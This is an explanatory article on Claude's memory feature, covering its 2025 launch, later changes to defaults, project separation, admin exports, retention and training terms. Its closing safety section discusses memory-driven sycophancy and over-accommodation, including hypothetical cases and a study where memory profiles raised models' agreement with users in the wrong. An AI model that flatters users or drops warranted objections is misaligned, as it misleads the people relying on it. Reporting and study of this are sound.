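# Anthropic's September 2025 Announcement of Memory for Claude

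## What did Anthropic announce in September 2025?

Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, makes the chatbot Claude. On 11 September 2025, it announced a feature called memory for customers on Team and Enterprise, its two plans for organizations. With memory, Claude would pick out facts about a person's work from their chats, save them as text, and use them in later chats without being asked. Anthropic also gave all users, including those on the free plan, incognito chats, which neither use memory nor add to it.

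Rival products already had similar features. OpenAI, for example, had begun testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. Anthropic announced its memory feature only a month after releasing chat search, which lets Claude look up old conversations when a user asks about them. Reporters and bloggers called both features "memory", but the two work differently.

### Why a chatbot forgets

The language model inside a chatbot takes in text, produces a continuation, and keeps nothing afterwards. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, compared this to a stateless function call, a computation whose output depends only on its current input. The model seems to remember earlier messages within a chat because the software resends the whole conversation with each new message. When a user starts a new chat, the software has no earlier messages to send.

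According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers who build their own products on Claude have to include the full conversation history with each request by default, and they can write Claude's earlier replies themselves. The model works from the text in the request, regardless of who wrote it.

Chatting with Claude also doesn't change the model. Willison quoted Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, who explained that tens of thousands of servers load the same model file, which never changes. If someone explains their company's product line to Claude in one chat, the model itself retains none of it for the next.

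Memory features get around this without changing the model. Software saves notes about the user and adds them to the input of each new chat. Willison called ChatGPT's early version "a relatively simple prompting trick", which is about right. The company still has to decide who writes the notes, how often, which chats receive them and who can read them. Anthropic's announcement mostly described those decisions.

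### Plans and projects

The features a user got depended on their plan. Individuals can use Claude on the Free plan or pay for Pro ($20 a month) or Max ($100 or $200 a month), according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan*. The Team and Enterprise plans are for organizations. When memory launched, VentureBeat reported that a Team seat cost $30 or $150 a month, depending on the type.

In mid-2025, people on the paid plans could also set up projects. Anthropic's *What are Projects?* describes a project as a self-contained workspace with its own chats, uploaded files and standing instructions. A consultant might keep one for each client. Anthropic treats chats inside a project differently from chats outside any project, both in search and in memory.

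### Chat search came first

Max, Team and Enterprise customers got chat search on 11 August 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. In the company's demonstration video, a user asks what they were working on before their vacation. Claude searches, lists five conversations that fit, and summarizes them so that the user can choose one to resume. A search inside a project covers only that project's chats, and other searches cover only chats outside projects.

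Anthropic spokesperson Ryan Donegan said that the feature was not persistent memory, that Claude would not build a profile of the user, and that it would search past conversations only when told to, according to BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*. Reporters saw these limits as a selling point. Since April 2025, ChatGPT had drawn on a user's past conversations to personalize its answer to any new prompt, and Engadget's *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to* described Claude's approach as more privacy-minded.

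On 11 September, Shlok Khemani, who reverse-engineers chatbot memory systems, published an account of how chat search worked, and Willison wrote about it the next day. In *Claude Memory*, Willison (2025) asked Claude to list its tools, which are functions it can call during a conversation. One tool searched past conversations by topic, and another fetched recent ones by date. Every chat began blank, and calls to these tools appeared on the screen, so users could see when Claude retrieved old material.

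Willison cared about this because he had had a bad experience with ChatGPT's approach to memory. Earlier that year, in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) described asking ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added a large sign for Half Moon Bay, the town where he lives, which he had not requested and which it had taken from earlier chats. He also had to rerun an experiment on whether a model could work out where he had taken a photograph, because the model already had his location. He complained that he had lost control of what went into the model's input.

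In the September post he added a second worry. When a model gets stuck on a bug, he opens a new chat to clear out the bad material, which wouldn't help if memory carried the failed attempt into the new chat. He was thinking of ChatGPT, and was partly reassured by Khemani's finding that its record of recent conversations held the user's messages but not the model's replies, so most of the model's mistakes would not carry over.

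### How the memory summary worked

Willison updated his post almost immediately to say that Anthropic had announced another feature the day before, and that it looked "much more similar to the OpenAI implementation". Anthropic's announcement showed a settings window with two switches, one for searching old chats and another to "Generate memory of chat history". Willison could not try the second because his plan did not include it.

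Anthropic has since replaced this design for most customers, but its help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* still explains it. Claude condensed a user's chats outside projects into a single text, the memory summary, which it rewrote every 24 hours. Each new chat outside a project began with the current summary in the model's input. Each project had a separate summary, and the main summary did not include project chats.

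In *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System*, Khemani (2026) estimated that Claude's summary was about 1,000 tokens, or some 750 words, written in complete sentences. The equivalent text for his ChatGPT account was almost 4,000 tokens of compressed keywords and changed only every few days. These are an outsider's estimates, though his figure of 24 hours between updates for Claude matches Anthropic's own. Khemani attributes the difference to how computing power was allocated. In his account, a long summary uses computing power in every chat that includes it, frequent rewriting uses it at each rewrite, and Anthropic devoted relatively more of it to rewriting.

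Suppose a salesperson drafted a proposal for a client last week and now opens a new chat to write the follow-up email. With chat search alone, Claude has no information about the proposal until the salesperson mentions it and asks Claude to find it. With the summary, the new chat may already include a note that the user is pursuing this client and sent a proposal, so Claude can start on the email. Claude still has to search for the proposal's wording, which is presumably why Anthropic kept both features. Chat search could already answer Anthropic's sample question for trying out memory, "what were we working on last week?"

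The drawback of the summary is that it brings in material from old chats without the user asking. The material is present from the first message, no tool call shows that it was added, and it may be wrong. Khemani found that his ChatGPT profile listed travel to both Thailand and Turkey in overlapping periods of 2025. He had discussed the two countries as alternatives and had gone only to Thailand. He reported no such mistake by Claude, but Claude's summary was also produced by a model summarizing conversations in the background, so it can probably contain similar mistakes.

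Willison's worry about the clean slate also applies here. His reassurance rested on a detail of ChatGPT and does not obviously carry over to Claude, because Anthropic described Claude's summary as a synthesis of the user's conversations and did not say that it left out Claude's replies. The daily schedule would have helped a little, since someone who abandoned a hopeless chat and opened another ten minutes later would normally have got a summary written before the trouble started. By the next day, the summary could include the failed approach.

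### What Anthropic said memory would do

*Bringing memory to teams at work*, a short product post from Anthropic, announced that Claude would learn a user's "professional context and work patterns", such as a team's processes, client needs, project details and priorities. Sales teams would keep track of clients across deals, and product teams would not have to restate their specifications. Although the post emphasized teams, each person had a separate memory summary drawn from their own chats.

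Anthropic promised a separate memory for each project. It said this separation had a practical purpose and was also "a safety guardrail" that would contain sensitive conversations. The concern was that information could leak between projects within a single user's account. Plans for a product launch might appear in work for a client, or a confidential discussion might influence an answer about general operations. Willison had asked for this arrangement in May, and OpenAI introduced it before Anthropic did. In *ChatGPT release notes*, Willison welcomed OpenAI's project-only memory in August as the feature he had most wanted.

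The guardrail relied on users to sort their chats into projects. It separated chats in different projects, but all chats outside projects went into the same summary, so a lawyer who discussed two clients in ordinary chats got no separation between them. By November 2026, Anthropic had loosened the boundary and kept a project's memory fully separate only if the user changed a setting.

Users could read the summary in their settings, where Anthropic said they would see "exactly what Claude remembers". They could change it by telling Claude what to focus on or ignore, and corrections took effect in the next conversation, before the daily rewrite. Willison saw the readable summary as an answer to one of his complaints about ChatGPT, whose summary he had been able to read only by coaxing the model into printing it. Being able to find an error, such as a false trip to Turkey, is very useful, though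 users have to do the checking themselves.

Anthropic called memory "fully optional". It was off until a user switched it on, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic lets Claude remember previous interactions to streamline work* (2025). During set-up, Claude could build its first summary from the user's existing chats. Enterprise administrators could disable memory for their whole organization at any time. Team plan administrators had no such control, so each member decided whether to use memory.

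In August, users who wanted to keep a single conversation out of later searches had to delete it or turn search off. Now they could click a ghost icon to start an incognito chat, which stayed out of the chat history and neither used memory nor added to it. Anthropic suggested incognito chats for sensitive brainstorming, confidential strategy, and starting fresh, an option Willison had worried about losing. Anthropic keeps incognito chats for at least 30 days, even if the user closes them.

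Finally, customers could import what another AI tool had stored about them, or export Claude's memory as a backup or to use elsewhere. VentureBeat reported that exports worked project by project and that imports were experimental. To import memory under the current instructions in Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the user pastes a prepared request into the other chatbot, asking it to list everything it has stored, and then pastes the answer into Claude. Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work, and Anthropic warns that an import may not always succeed.

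The launch was slightly more staggered than the announcement suggested. Anthropic wrote that memory was rolling out to Team and Enterprise users "starting today" and that incognito chat was available to all users. However, its release notes list memory for Team plans and incognito chats for Free, Pro, Max and Team plans under 11 September, and both features for Enterprise plans under 18 September.

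### The safety paragraph

Anthropic discussed safety in a two-sentence paragraph near the end of the announcement. It acknowledged that "Memory introduces new safety considerations" but did not name any. The company said it had designed the feature to be useful at work while avoiding sensitive conversations and topics. It described the release as phased and said it would keep evaluating and testing how memory behaved across the different ways people use Claude before making it more widely available.

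Anthropic reported no tests or results, and it did not explain how Claude would recognize a sensitive topic or what would happen when one came up. It also used the word "sensitive" in two ways. In the passage on projects, the word refers to confidential business information, which Claude was supposed to remember but keep within the relevant project. In the safety paragraph, it refers to things Claude was supposed to avoid, and Anthropic gave no examples of them.

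Starting with workplaces makes some sense as a precaution, because a summary of someone's sales pipeline is less likely to do harm than a summary of their private troubles. But a customer reading the post in September could rely only on the company's description of its intentions. Six weeks later, when Anthropic extended memory to individual subscribers, it said it had tested the feature for harmful effects, as Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) reported.

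## How did memory change as it reached other plans?

Individual subscribers got memory on 23 October 2025, when Anthropic released it on the Max plan and began a two-week rollout to Pro. Free users got it on 2 March 2026, according to Anthropic's release notes. The larger changes came that summer. On 10 July, Anthropic replaced the daily summary with separate entries that Claude writes during a chat. On 25 August, it began sharing those entries with Cowork, its agent for office tasks such as reports and spreadsheets.

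Alongside the free release, Anthropic promoted a tool for importing memories from rival chatbots. Team and Enterprise customers already had an experimental version in September 2025, and in October Maginative's *Anthropic Brings Project-Based Memory to Paid Claude Users* described import and export as a way to reduce lock-in. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* addressed a new audience, people who had spent months teaching another chatbot how they worked, and promised to bring over what mattered in under a minute. A chatbot's stored notes about someone give that person a reason to stay with it, and a free plan is less attractive if trying it means explaining everything again.

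### Writing during the chat

Anthropic calls the new entries topics. Each is a short text about one subject, and users can read, edit or delete it without changing the others. Claude decides what to save, though users can also tell it to remember something.

The most obvious gain is that memory updates faster. Suppose a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, then opens a new chat an hour later. Under the old design, that chat would probably have started with the previous day's summary and the wrong date, unless the user had told Claude to correct its memory. With topics, Claude can record the new date at once, and the next chat starts with it. Corrections are also simpler. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a firm's old name, which the user fixes in one entry and never has to fix again.

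The same speed gives users less time for second thoughts. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* objected that the change removes the pause at the end of a conversation, when a user might decide not to keep it. That pause was often longer, because Claude rewrote the summary once a day rather than after each chat, so a user who regretted a conversation could often delete it before it reached the summary. Now Claude may write an entry before the conversation ends, and deleting the conversation does not remove the entry.

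The daily schedule had accidentally protected people like Willison, who open a new chat to get away from a failed attempt. Memory topics also weaken that protection, because Claude may now record the attempt straight away, since Anthropic lists "project details and ongoing work" among the things Claude saves. By November 2026, users had the better option of turning memory off for a single chat, but only before sending its first message. That chat neither uses memory nor adds to it, but unlike an incognito chat, it stays in the user's history.

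Anthropic also widened what memory was for. It had described the old summary as focused on work: a person's role, projects, working style and technical preferences. Its description of memory topics keeps all of these and adds "the people and places in your work and life". The addition makes sense for a product that now served individuals, but it is a big change from the feature Anthropic had introduced using sales pipelines and product specifications as examples.

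During the migration from the old summary, anyone who thought Claude had forgotten something could export the old text until 9 September 2026 and paste the missing part back into Claude. In November, a small number of Team and Enterprise organizations still used the old summary.

### Sharing memory with Cowork

Cowork began as a research preview in January 2026. A user describes a job and Cowork carries it out over many steps, working with files and connected services. Until 25 August, it did not share Claude's chat memory. Now someone can plan a conference in chat and ask Cowork for a budget, and Cowork will already have the city, speakers and headcount. Information from Cowork tasks also carries over into chat.

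The sharing applies only to tasks that run on Anthropic's servers. Tasks that run on the user's own computer don't use memory. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, was not included in the sharing.

TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) pointed out that people could not keep memory on in chat while stopping Cowork from using it. Running tasks locally was a partial workaround, but that option is disappearing. In September, Anthropic began merging chat and Cowork into a single interface for Pro and Max users. People with the merged version cannot run tasks locally, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, though they can turn memory off for a single task the same way they would for a single chat.

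Memory errors can matter somewhat more in Cowork. If Claude has stored the wrong headcount for the conference, a user may notice and correct it in a chat, but in a Cowork task the error can end up in a finished budget.

### From off to on

In October 2025, Pro and Max subscribers had to turn memory on, as Team and Enterprise customers had the month before. By 25 August 2026, it was on by default for Free, Pro and Max users. Anthropic's release notes have no entry for the change in default, so it could have happened at any point in those ten months. The company later applied the same default to Ultra, a newer plan for individuals.

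Memory reached organizations more slowly, and for a while Anthropic gave two accounts of their default setting. In its August announcement, the company wrote that administrators controlled whether memory was available and that it stayed off for each member until that member turned it on. In the version of its help article stored on 31 August, Anthropic wrote that memory was off for the whole organization until an owner (an account administrator) turned it on. Anthropic also wrote in its August release note that memory was "off by default" for Team and Enterprise organizations, but later removed that sentence.

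By November, the organization-wide setting was on by default, and the default for individual members depended on when the organization was created. In most organizations created on or after 31 October 2026, memory starts on for each member, who can turn it off. In older organizations, each member still has to turn it on. Changing plans does not change the default, so a company that opened a Team account in 2025 and moves to Enterprise in 2027 will keep the older one.

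However, memory is off by default in new organizations that have enabled Claude's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and in those on Claude's government platforms or Claude for Teachers. It also stays off for anyone who previously turned it off with the same account.

Anthropic called memory "fully optional" in September 2025, and it still is, in that anyone can turn it off. But it is now on by default for new users, which it was not a year earlier. That change probably affected more people than any of the new functions did.

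### What happened to the walls between projects

In the 2025 announcement, Anthropic promised that each project would have its own memory, which it described as a safety guardrail. A consultant might keep one project for client A, another for client B, and have ordinary chats outside both. The notes from the ordinary chats make up the consultant's account memory. The table shows which notes Claude could use in each project and in the ordinary chats.

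| Where the consultant is chatting | 2025 design | Default in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | A's memory | A's memory and account memory |
| Project B | B's memory | B's memory and account memory |
| Outside both projects | Account memory | Account memory, and memory from A and B |

Under the 2025 design, Claude kept the three sets of notes separate. Under the new default, it still does not use one client's project memory in the other client's project, but it can use account memory in both. It can also refer to both project memories when the consultant is chatting outside the projects.

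To restore the old arrangement for client A, the consultant has to open that project's page and turn off the "Use account memory" setting. The name is slightly misleading, because turning it off also keeps A's memory out of ordinary chats. Someone with ten confidential clients would have to change the setting in ten projects.

The new default has advantages. If the consultant explains in an ordinary chat how they like reports laid out, Claude can follow that in both projects. Previously, the consultant had to repeat it in each one. The consultant can also ask in an ordinary chat what needs doing this week and get an answer that covers both clients.

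The rules also seem to leave an indirect route from A to B. Suppose that in that ordinary chat about the week's work, Claude mentions from A's memory that client A plans to close a factory. The consultant discusses the closure, and Claude saves a note about it. Because this chat is outside any project, the note goes into account memory, which Claude can use in project B. This is an inference from Anthropic's description of the rules, which doesn't cover such a case, and Anthropic may have measures that prevent it. If the route exists, turning off "Use account memory" in either project would close it, at the start in A or at the end in B.

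Chat search is still more restricted. In an ordinary chat, Claude can use the notes it made from the consultant's conversations about client A, but it cannot look up the conversations themselves.

Anthropic did not announce in its release notes that it had loosened the separation between projects, but successive versions of its help pages show roughly when it happened. In June 2026, Anthropic still promised on its import page that Claude kept project context separate "so nothing bleeds together". On 23 August, it wrote in its guide to Cowork projects that what Claude learned in one project did not carry over to others. A copy of the main help article stored on 31 August, six days after the Cowork announcement, still described each project's memory as separate from other projects and from ordinary chats.

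On 21 October, the blogger Constantin Gonzalez described a different arrangement in *Claude’s memory is like the movie “Memento”, and that’s a good thing* (Gonzalez, 2026). He explained that Claude used a project's notes together with what it had stored about the user in general, and that a switch on the project page would isolate the project. He did not mention information leaving a project. By 15 November, Anthropic's *How can I create and manage projects?* described information moving both into and out of projects. So Claude seems to have started using account memory in projects between 31 August and 21 October, and project memory had become usable outside them by mid-November. These dates depend on Anthropic having kept its help pages up to date.

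Gonzalez wrote his post for a friend, Felix, who had asked in July whether he could have memory in a project only. Felix wanted to avoid being reminded of something he had written years ago in a completely different context; he was not worried about privacy. Under the new default, a user like Felix gets the mixing he wanted to avoid unless he finds the switch. It is strange that Anthropic did not list this change in its release notes, since it had once presented the boundary as a protection and the notes include changes as small as a new setting for break reminders.

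The arrangement may change again. Anthropic is testing a new version of projects and has started moving some users' existing projects to it.

### Sensitive topics

On 25 August 2026, Anthropic also explained more fully which subjects Claude should leave out of memory. By default, Claude does not store information about a user's health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity or "other similar areas". Users can allow all of these with one setting, "Include sensitive topics in memory". The first time Claude declines to save something for this reason, it shows a notice offering the setting.

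The setting applies only to later conversations, so Claude does not go back through old chats for what it previously left out. Each time Claude saves something sensitive, a notice appears above the message box so the user can review it. Older versions of the mobile app cannot show the notice, and Claude does not save sensitive information there. If the user turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has stored. In organizations, an owner has to allow the setting before members can turn it on.

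Claude is never supposed to store certain kinds of information, even when a user asks. Anthropic lists government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status, and its August announcement adds anything that breaks its usage policy. Claude tells the user when it can't save something for one of these reasons. Since November, Anthropic has let some American subscribers link their bank accounts to Claude, and it designed memory to save nothing from a chat in which Claude has used those accounts.

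In September 2025, Anthropic presented avoiding sensitive topics as an aim of memory's design. A year later, it argued that some people may find it useful for Claude to remember things that others consider sensitive. Its example was a gluten allergy, which Claude could take into account when suggesting recipes. Both positions exclude sensitive subjects by default, but the later one leaves most of the decision to the user.

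The argument is sound for the allergy. Someone who has to mention it in every chat about food gains nothing from Claude's discretion. But the allergy is about the easiest case Anthropic could have picked, and users can't choose which subjects the setting covers. A user who turns it on for recipes also allows Claude to keep notes on their depression, their faith and how they vote, and has to delete any they don't want. The notices make deleting them practical, but according to The Next Web, David Gewirtz of ZDNET raised the concern that a warning every time may not reassure someone who is struggling with something and wants help.

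The default may also let through much that people would consider private. Gonzalez cites Dash and colleagues (2026), who examined 2,050 memory entries donated by 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had written 96% of them without being asked, and about half contained what the researchers called psychological insights, such as wishes, intentions and emotions. Gonzalez knew of no equivalent figures for Claude, but would be surprised if any assistant's notes contained none of this material. Anthropic's list of sensitive subjects does not name emotions or intentions, so whether Claude leaves them out depends on how it interprets "other similar areas".

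## Who can see, switch off or delete what Claude remembers?

Claude selects most of what goes into memory, so users control it mainly by correcting or deleting entries afterwards. On Team and Enterprise plans, the employer can also switch memory off for everyone and get copies of the chats and the memory entries Claude made from them.

### Controls for users

Users can correct or delete topics in their settings, or tell Claude in a chat to change or forget something. Deleting a topic does not delete the original chat, and on paid plans Claude can still find that chat if the user asks.

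This works well for a mistake the user already knows about. But users have to look for entries they didn't ask for, because Anthropic promises a notice only when Claude saves something on a sensitive topic. Nearly all the ChatGPT entries that Dash and colleagues studied were saved without the user asking. If Claude's are similar, a user who never opens the settings page has little idea what Claude has saved.

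A user can turn memory off for a single chat. In that chat, Claude does not use its memory, including any project memory, or search old chats. However, Claude can still find the chat later by searching from another one.

To stop memory, the user turns off "Generate memory from chats" and chooses to either pause or reset it. While memory is paused, Claude keeps its existing entries but doesn't use them or add new ones, and it never goes back over conversations held during the pause. Anthropic says users can delete individual entries "while memory is on", so someone who paused memory because of a bad entry probably has to turn it back on to delete that entry.

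A reset permanently deletes all of Claude's memory, including the memory of every project. A consultant who wants a fresh start only in ordinary chats should instead delete what Claude remembers from those chats topic by topic, since a reset would also delete the notes on every client.

Neither option deletes chats or turns off chat search, which has its own setting. TechRepublic advised readers to check both settings if they want to limit what Claude can draw on.

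### Controls for owners

An owner can switch memory off for the whole organization but cannot switch it on for a member. Team owners, who lacked this switch at launch, now have it too. Enterprise owners can also leave memory out of the custom roles they give particular members.

Even after an owner switches memory off, Claude Tag (which works in Slack), Claude Science and some projects keep using their own memory. Switching memory off also doesn't delete what Claude has already stored. Members can't view or delete those entries in their settings while memory is off, and Claude can use them again if an owner turns it back on.

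If a company turns memory off after a scare about confidential data, the entries that caused the scare remain, and employees can no longer delete them. The company would do better to ask everyone to reset their memory before turning it off.

Owners cannot open a member's memory entries in Claude, but the organization's data exports include them. According to Anthropic's *Export your organization's data*, only a Primary Owner, the organization's top administrator, can request an export. Anthropic then emails a download link that expires after 24 hours. This procedure should keep managers from casually browsing a colleague's memory, but an employer can still see the entries by having the Primary Owner request an export.

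Turning memory off doesn't remove the entries from exports either, so a Primary Owner can obtain Claude's notes about an employee while the employee can't see them in Claude. Employees can export their own data only if an owner has allowed it, according to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*.

Anthropic's commercial terms put the employer in this position by making it, as the customer, the "controller" of what its users submit. This means that the employer decides how Anthropic may use the data, and Anthropic is the "processor" acting for it. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require the customer to inform users that they are on an administered service. Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?* lists members' conversations, uploaded files and usage patterns as data that an export may contain. The list omits memory, so an employee who read only this page would not know that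 the employer can also get Claude's notes.

Enterprise organizations have two further ways to track what members do. One is the audit log, a downloadable record of events from the past 180 days. It shows when a member created, renamed or deleted a chat, when someone exported the organization's data, and when an owner switched memory on or off. It doesn't include the content of chats or members' edits to their own memory.

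The other is the Compliance API, which lets a company's own software retrieve and delete members' chats, files and projects. Only the Primary Owner can enable it, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*. Its activity feed is far more detailed than the audit log, and Anthropic's *Query compliance activities* lists more than 600 types of event. One type covers changes to a user's private memory in Claude Code, but the list has no equivalent for chat memory.

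This gap gives employees some privacy, since they can delete a topic without the log recording it. It also makes errors harder to investigate. If Claude puts a wrong figure in a report because a memory entry was wrong, and the employee then corrects the entry, the log will have no record of the change.

### What an incognito chat hides

An incognito chat stays out of memory, later searches and the user's history, but Anthropic still has the text, and on Team and Enterprise plans the employer can get it. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says that owners' exports and the Compliance API both include these chats.

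When the feature launched, a spokesperson told VentureBeat that Anthropic kept these chats for at least 30 days, for safety and legal reasons. VentureBeat warned that it was unclear whether the messages were ever deleted. That was a fair complaint, because a minimum sets no deadline for deletion.

Anthropic's help article on memory says the company keeps incognito chats for at least 30 days. *How long do you store my organization's data?* now says that Anthropic deletes them within 30 days unless it has flagged them as breaking its usage policy. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but users should probably expect the text to exist for about a month, or longer if their employer has set a longer retention period. Anthropic can keep flagged chats for up to two years.

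Even in an incognito chat, Claude can read the preferences and custom styles in the user's profile. If a manager's preferences mention that she runs a hospital's HR department, she would have to remove that detail from her profile to get an answer that didn't take it into account.

Users cannot start an incognito chat inside a project, where the closest substitute is a chat with memory off. They also cannot reopen an incognito chat after closing it. At work, the employer can still export the text after the employee loses access to it.

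### What happens when a user deletes a chat

Under the original design, when a user deleted a chat, the next daily rewrite of the summary left out whatever had come from it. Memory topics remain after the user deletes a chat, so the user has to find and delete them separately. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. One possible reason is that Claude may update a single topic from several chats, so deleting one chat doesn't determine what should happen to the topic.

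The chat itself disappears from the user's history immediately and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days.

Suppose an employee on an Enterprise plan uses Claude to plan a confidential reorganization. Memory and chat search are on, the chat is outside any project, and the company has not set a retention period. The table shows what remains afterwards for each kind of chat.

| Kind of chat | What Claude can recall | What the employee sees | What a Primary Owner can export |
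|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Any entries it saved, and the chat through search | The chat and the entries | The chat and the entries |
| Memory off | The chat, through search | The chat | The chat |
| Incognito | Nothing | Nothing after closing the chat | The chat, for about 30 days |
| Ordinary, later deleted | Any entries it saved | The entries | The entries but not the chat |

The last row applies if the Primary Owner requests the export after the employee has deleted the chat. The Compliance API still lists a deleted chat, as Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects* explains, but gives only details such as the date of deletion, not the chat's name or text.

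Incognito may be the wrong choice for an employee who wants to keep the plan from the rest of the company. The text remains available for export for about a month, and Anthropic describes no way for the employee to delete it sooner. A chat with memory off, deleted as soon as the work is done, leaves less behind because Claude saves no memory entries from it and later exports do not contain it. This does not work if the company exports the chat before it is deleted, or if the company's software regularly copies new chats through the Compliance API.

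An employee who deletes an ordinary chat about a planned reorganization may believe the plan is gone, then ask Claude a month later to write a message to the team and find the reorganization mentioned in the draft.

### Retention periods

Anthropic keeps an organization's chats indefinitely by default. Enterprise owners can set a shorter period, with a minimum of 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. The period runs from the last activity in a chat, and opening the chat counts as activity, so a chat that someone opens every few weeks never expires. If the period is 30 days and a chat was last opened on 1 March, Anthropic deletes it after 31 March.

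Chats inside a project follow the project's retention period instead, and Anthropic keeps projects indefinitely unless an owner sets a period for them too. A company that sets 30 days for chats and nothing for projects will therefore keep all its project chats. If an employee moves the reorganization chat into a project, the 30-day limit no longer applies to it.

The retention period applies to memory only in organizations that use the new interface combining chat and Cowork, and only to account memory. Anthropic deletes an entry if neither Claude nor the user has updated it within that period, and may delete only part of an entry. The rule also covers entries made before the owner set the period, and it still applies while memory is off. This partly solves the problem of the company that switched memory off too early, since its old entries will eventually expire. Project memory lasts until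 someone deletes the project or the project's own retention period ends.

A chat and the entries from it can expire at different times. If the period is 90 days and nobody opens the reorganization chat after 1 March, Anthropic deletes it after 30 May. But if Claude added a new date to the entry on 15 May, during another conversation, at least part of that entry could last until mid-August. The old summary lost a chat's content when the chat expired. A company that set a retention period to limit what it holds about a sensitive matter now has to consider memory separately.

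### Whether Anthropic trains models on these chats

By default, Anthropic does not train its models on the chats of the employee planning the reorganization. In the commercial version of *Is my data used for model training?*, the company says it trains on what Team and Enterprise users type, and on Claude's replies, only if those users send feedback or otherwise allow it.

If the employee clicks the thumbs-down button because Claude got the reporting lines wrong, the feedback exception applies, so Anthropic may use the chat for training and keeps the data associated with the feedback for five years. An organization can also opt in as a whole through the Development Partner Program, which lets Anthropic train models on the data the organization submits.

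The terms for individuals are different, and they changed two weeks before the memory announcement. On 28 August 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) asked people on the Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether the company could train on their chats. Existing users had until 8 October to decide, and after that they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. The German technology site heise online stressed in *Opt-out required* that people who didn't want their chats used had to object, and pointed out that Anthropic had previously set itself apart from competitors by not training on chats.

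If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep new chats, and old ones the user resumes, in its training systems for up to five years, in a form that it says no longer identifies the user. According to *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic does not use incognito chats to improve Claude, even if the user has allowed training. It also excludes deleted chats from future training, but it leaves them in training runs that have already started and cannot remove them from models it has already trained.

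Anthropic says in the consumer version of its page on training that, even if a user refuses permission, it may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces the usage policy.

Anthropic promises not to train future models on deleted chats, but memory can carry information from those chats into new ones. Suppose someone who allows training tells Claude about a divorce, with sensitive topics switched on, and later deletes the chat to keep it out of future models. The entry about the divorce stays in memory unless the user deletes that too. If Claude mentions the divorce in a new chat, Anthropic may use that chat for training unless the user also deletes it.

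## What is known about the safety of Claude's memory?

On 23 October 2025, as memory reached individual subscribers, Anthropic said it had tested the feature on sensitive topics related to users' wellbeing and on unusual cases. BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers* quoted Anthropic as saying it had checked whether memory might "reinforce harmful patterns in conversations", lead to "over-accommodation", or "enable attempts to bypass our safeguards". Over-accommodation means Claude gives way too readily to a user. It is close to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

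Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade* quoted Anthropic as saying that its tests for these problems had found areas where Claude's responses "needed refinement", and that it had made "targeted adjustments to how memory functions". Axios wrote that Anthropic had run the tests to confirm that memory wouldn't cause the problems, which wrongly makes it sound as if Claude simply passed.

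That is more than Anthropic told customers in September, when it mentioned safety considerations without naming any. But in the passages that BGR and Engadget quoted, Anthropic did not explain how it ran the tests, which models it used, how often Claude failed or what it changed. "Needed refinement" could describe a slightly overfamiliar tone or an answer that put someone in danger, and the adjustments could have cut failures from 10% to 1% or only from 50% to 40%.

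The statement is also about the old daily summary, which most users no longer have. Anthropic may well have tested memory topics too, but its August 2026 announcement mentions no tests.

Outside researchers have published much more detail. They tested several Claude models, but used memories they had written themselves or produced with other companies' software, not Claude's own memory feature.

### How memory could go wrong

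Suppose a landlord tells Claude that he keeps part of each tenant's deposit to pay for repainting. Claude explains that landlords generally can't charge tenants for ordinary wear and tear. The landlord changes the subject, and Claude saves a note that he deducts repainting costs from deposits. A month later he asks Claude to write a letter to a departing tenant, and Claude includes the deduction.

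The note accurately describes what he does but leaves out that Claude disagreed. If he had asked for the letter in the original chat, Claude's objection would still have been in the model's input.

A stored preference can lead Claude to be too accommodating. For example, a founder might mention once that harsh feedback on her pitch put her off working on it, and Claude might then go easy on every later draft, even one with revenue figures that don't add up.

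Harmful patterns are harder to spot because each chat may look fine on its own. If someone often worries that their colleagues are shutting them out, Claude's memory may record this as fact. Claude then starts each chat from that assumption, when without memory it might have asked what had happened. The default ban on storing sensitive topics may not prevent this, because trouble with colleagues isn't obviously a matter of health or belief.

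Claude sometimes has to judge a request by who is asking and why. With memory, something a user said about themselves in one chat, true or not, can affect that judgment in another.

### Experiments on sycophancy

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing over-accommodation with real people's data. Thirty-eight students at American colleges used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. A model then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile.

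The researchers gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had decided that the person had behaved badly. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4 gave sycophantic answers 36% of the time when it had no information about the user. Adding a memory profile raised that rate by 33 percentage points. The increase was 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change.

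When Claude received the student's actual conversations instead of the profile, its rate rose by only 2 points. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize that came with the profile may have mattered more than the information about the user. If so, the safety of Claude's memory depends a lot on how Anthropic tells Claude to use it. The experiment also limited answers to 75 words, which left little room for tactful criticism.

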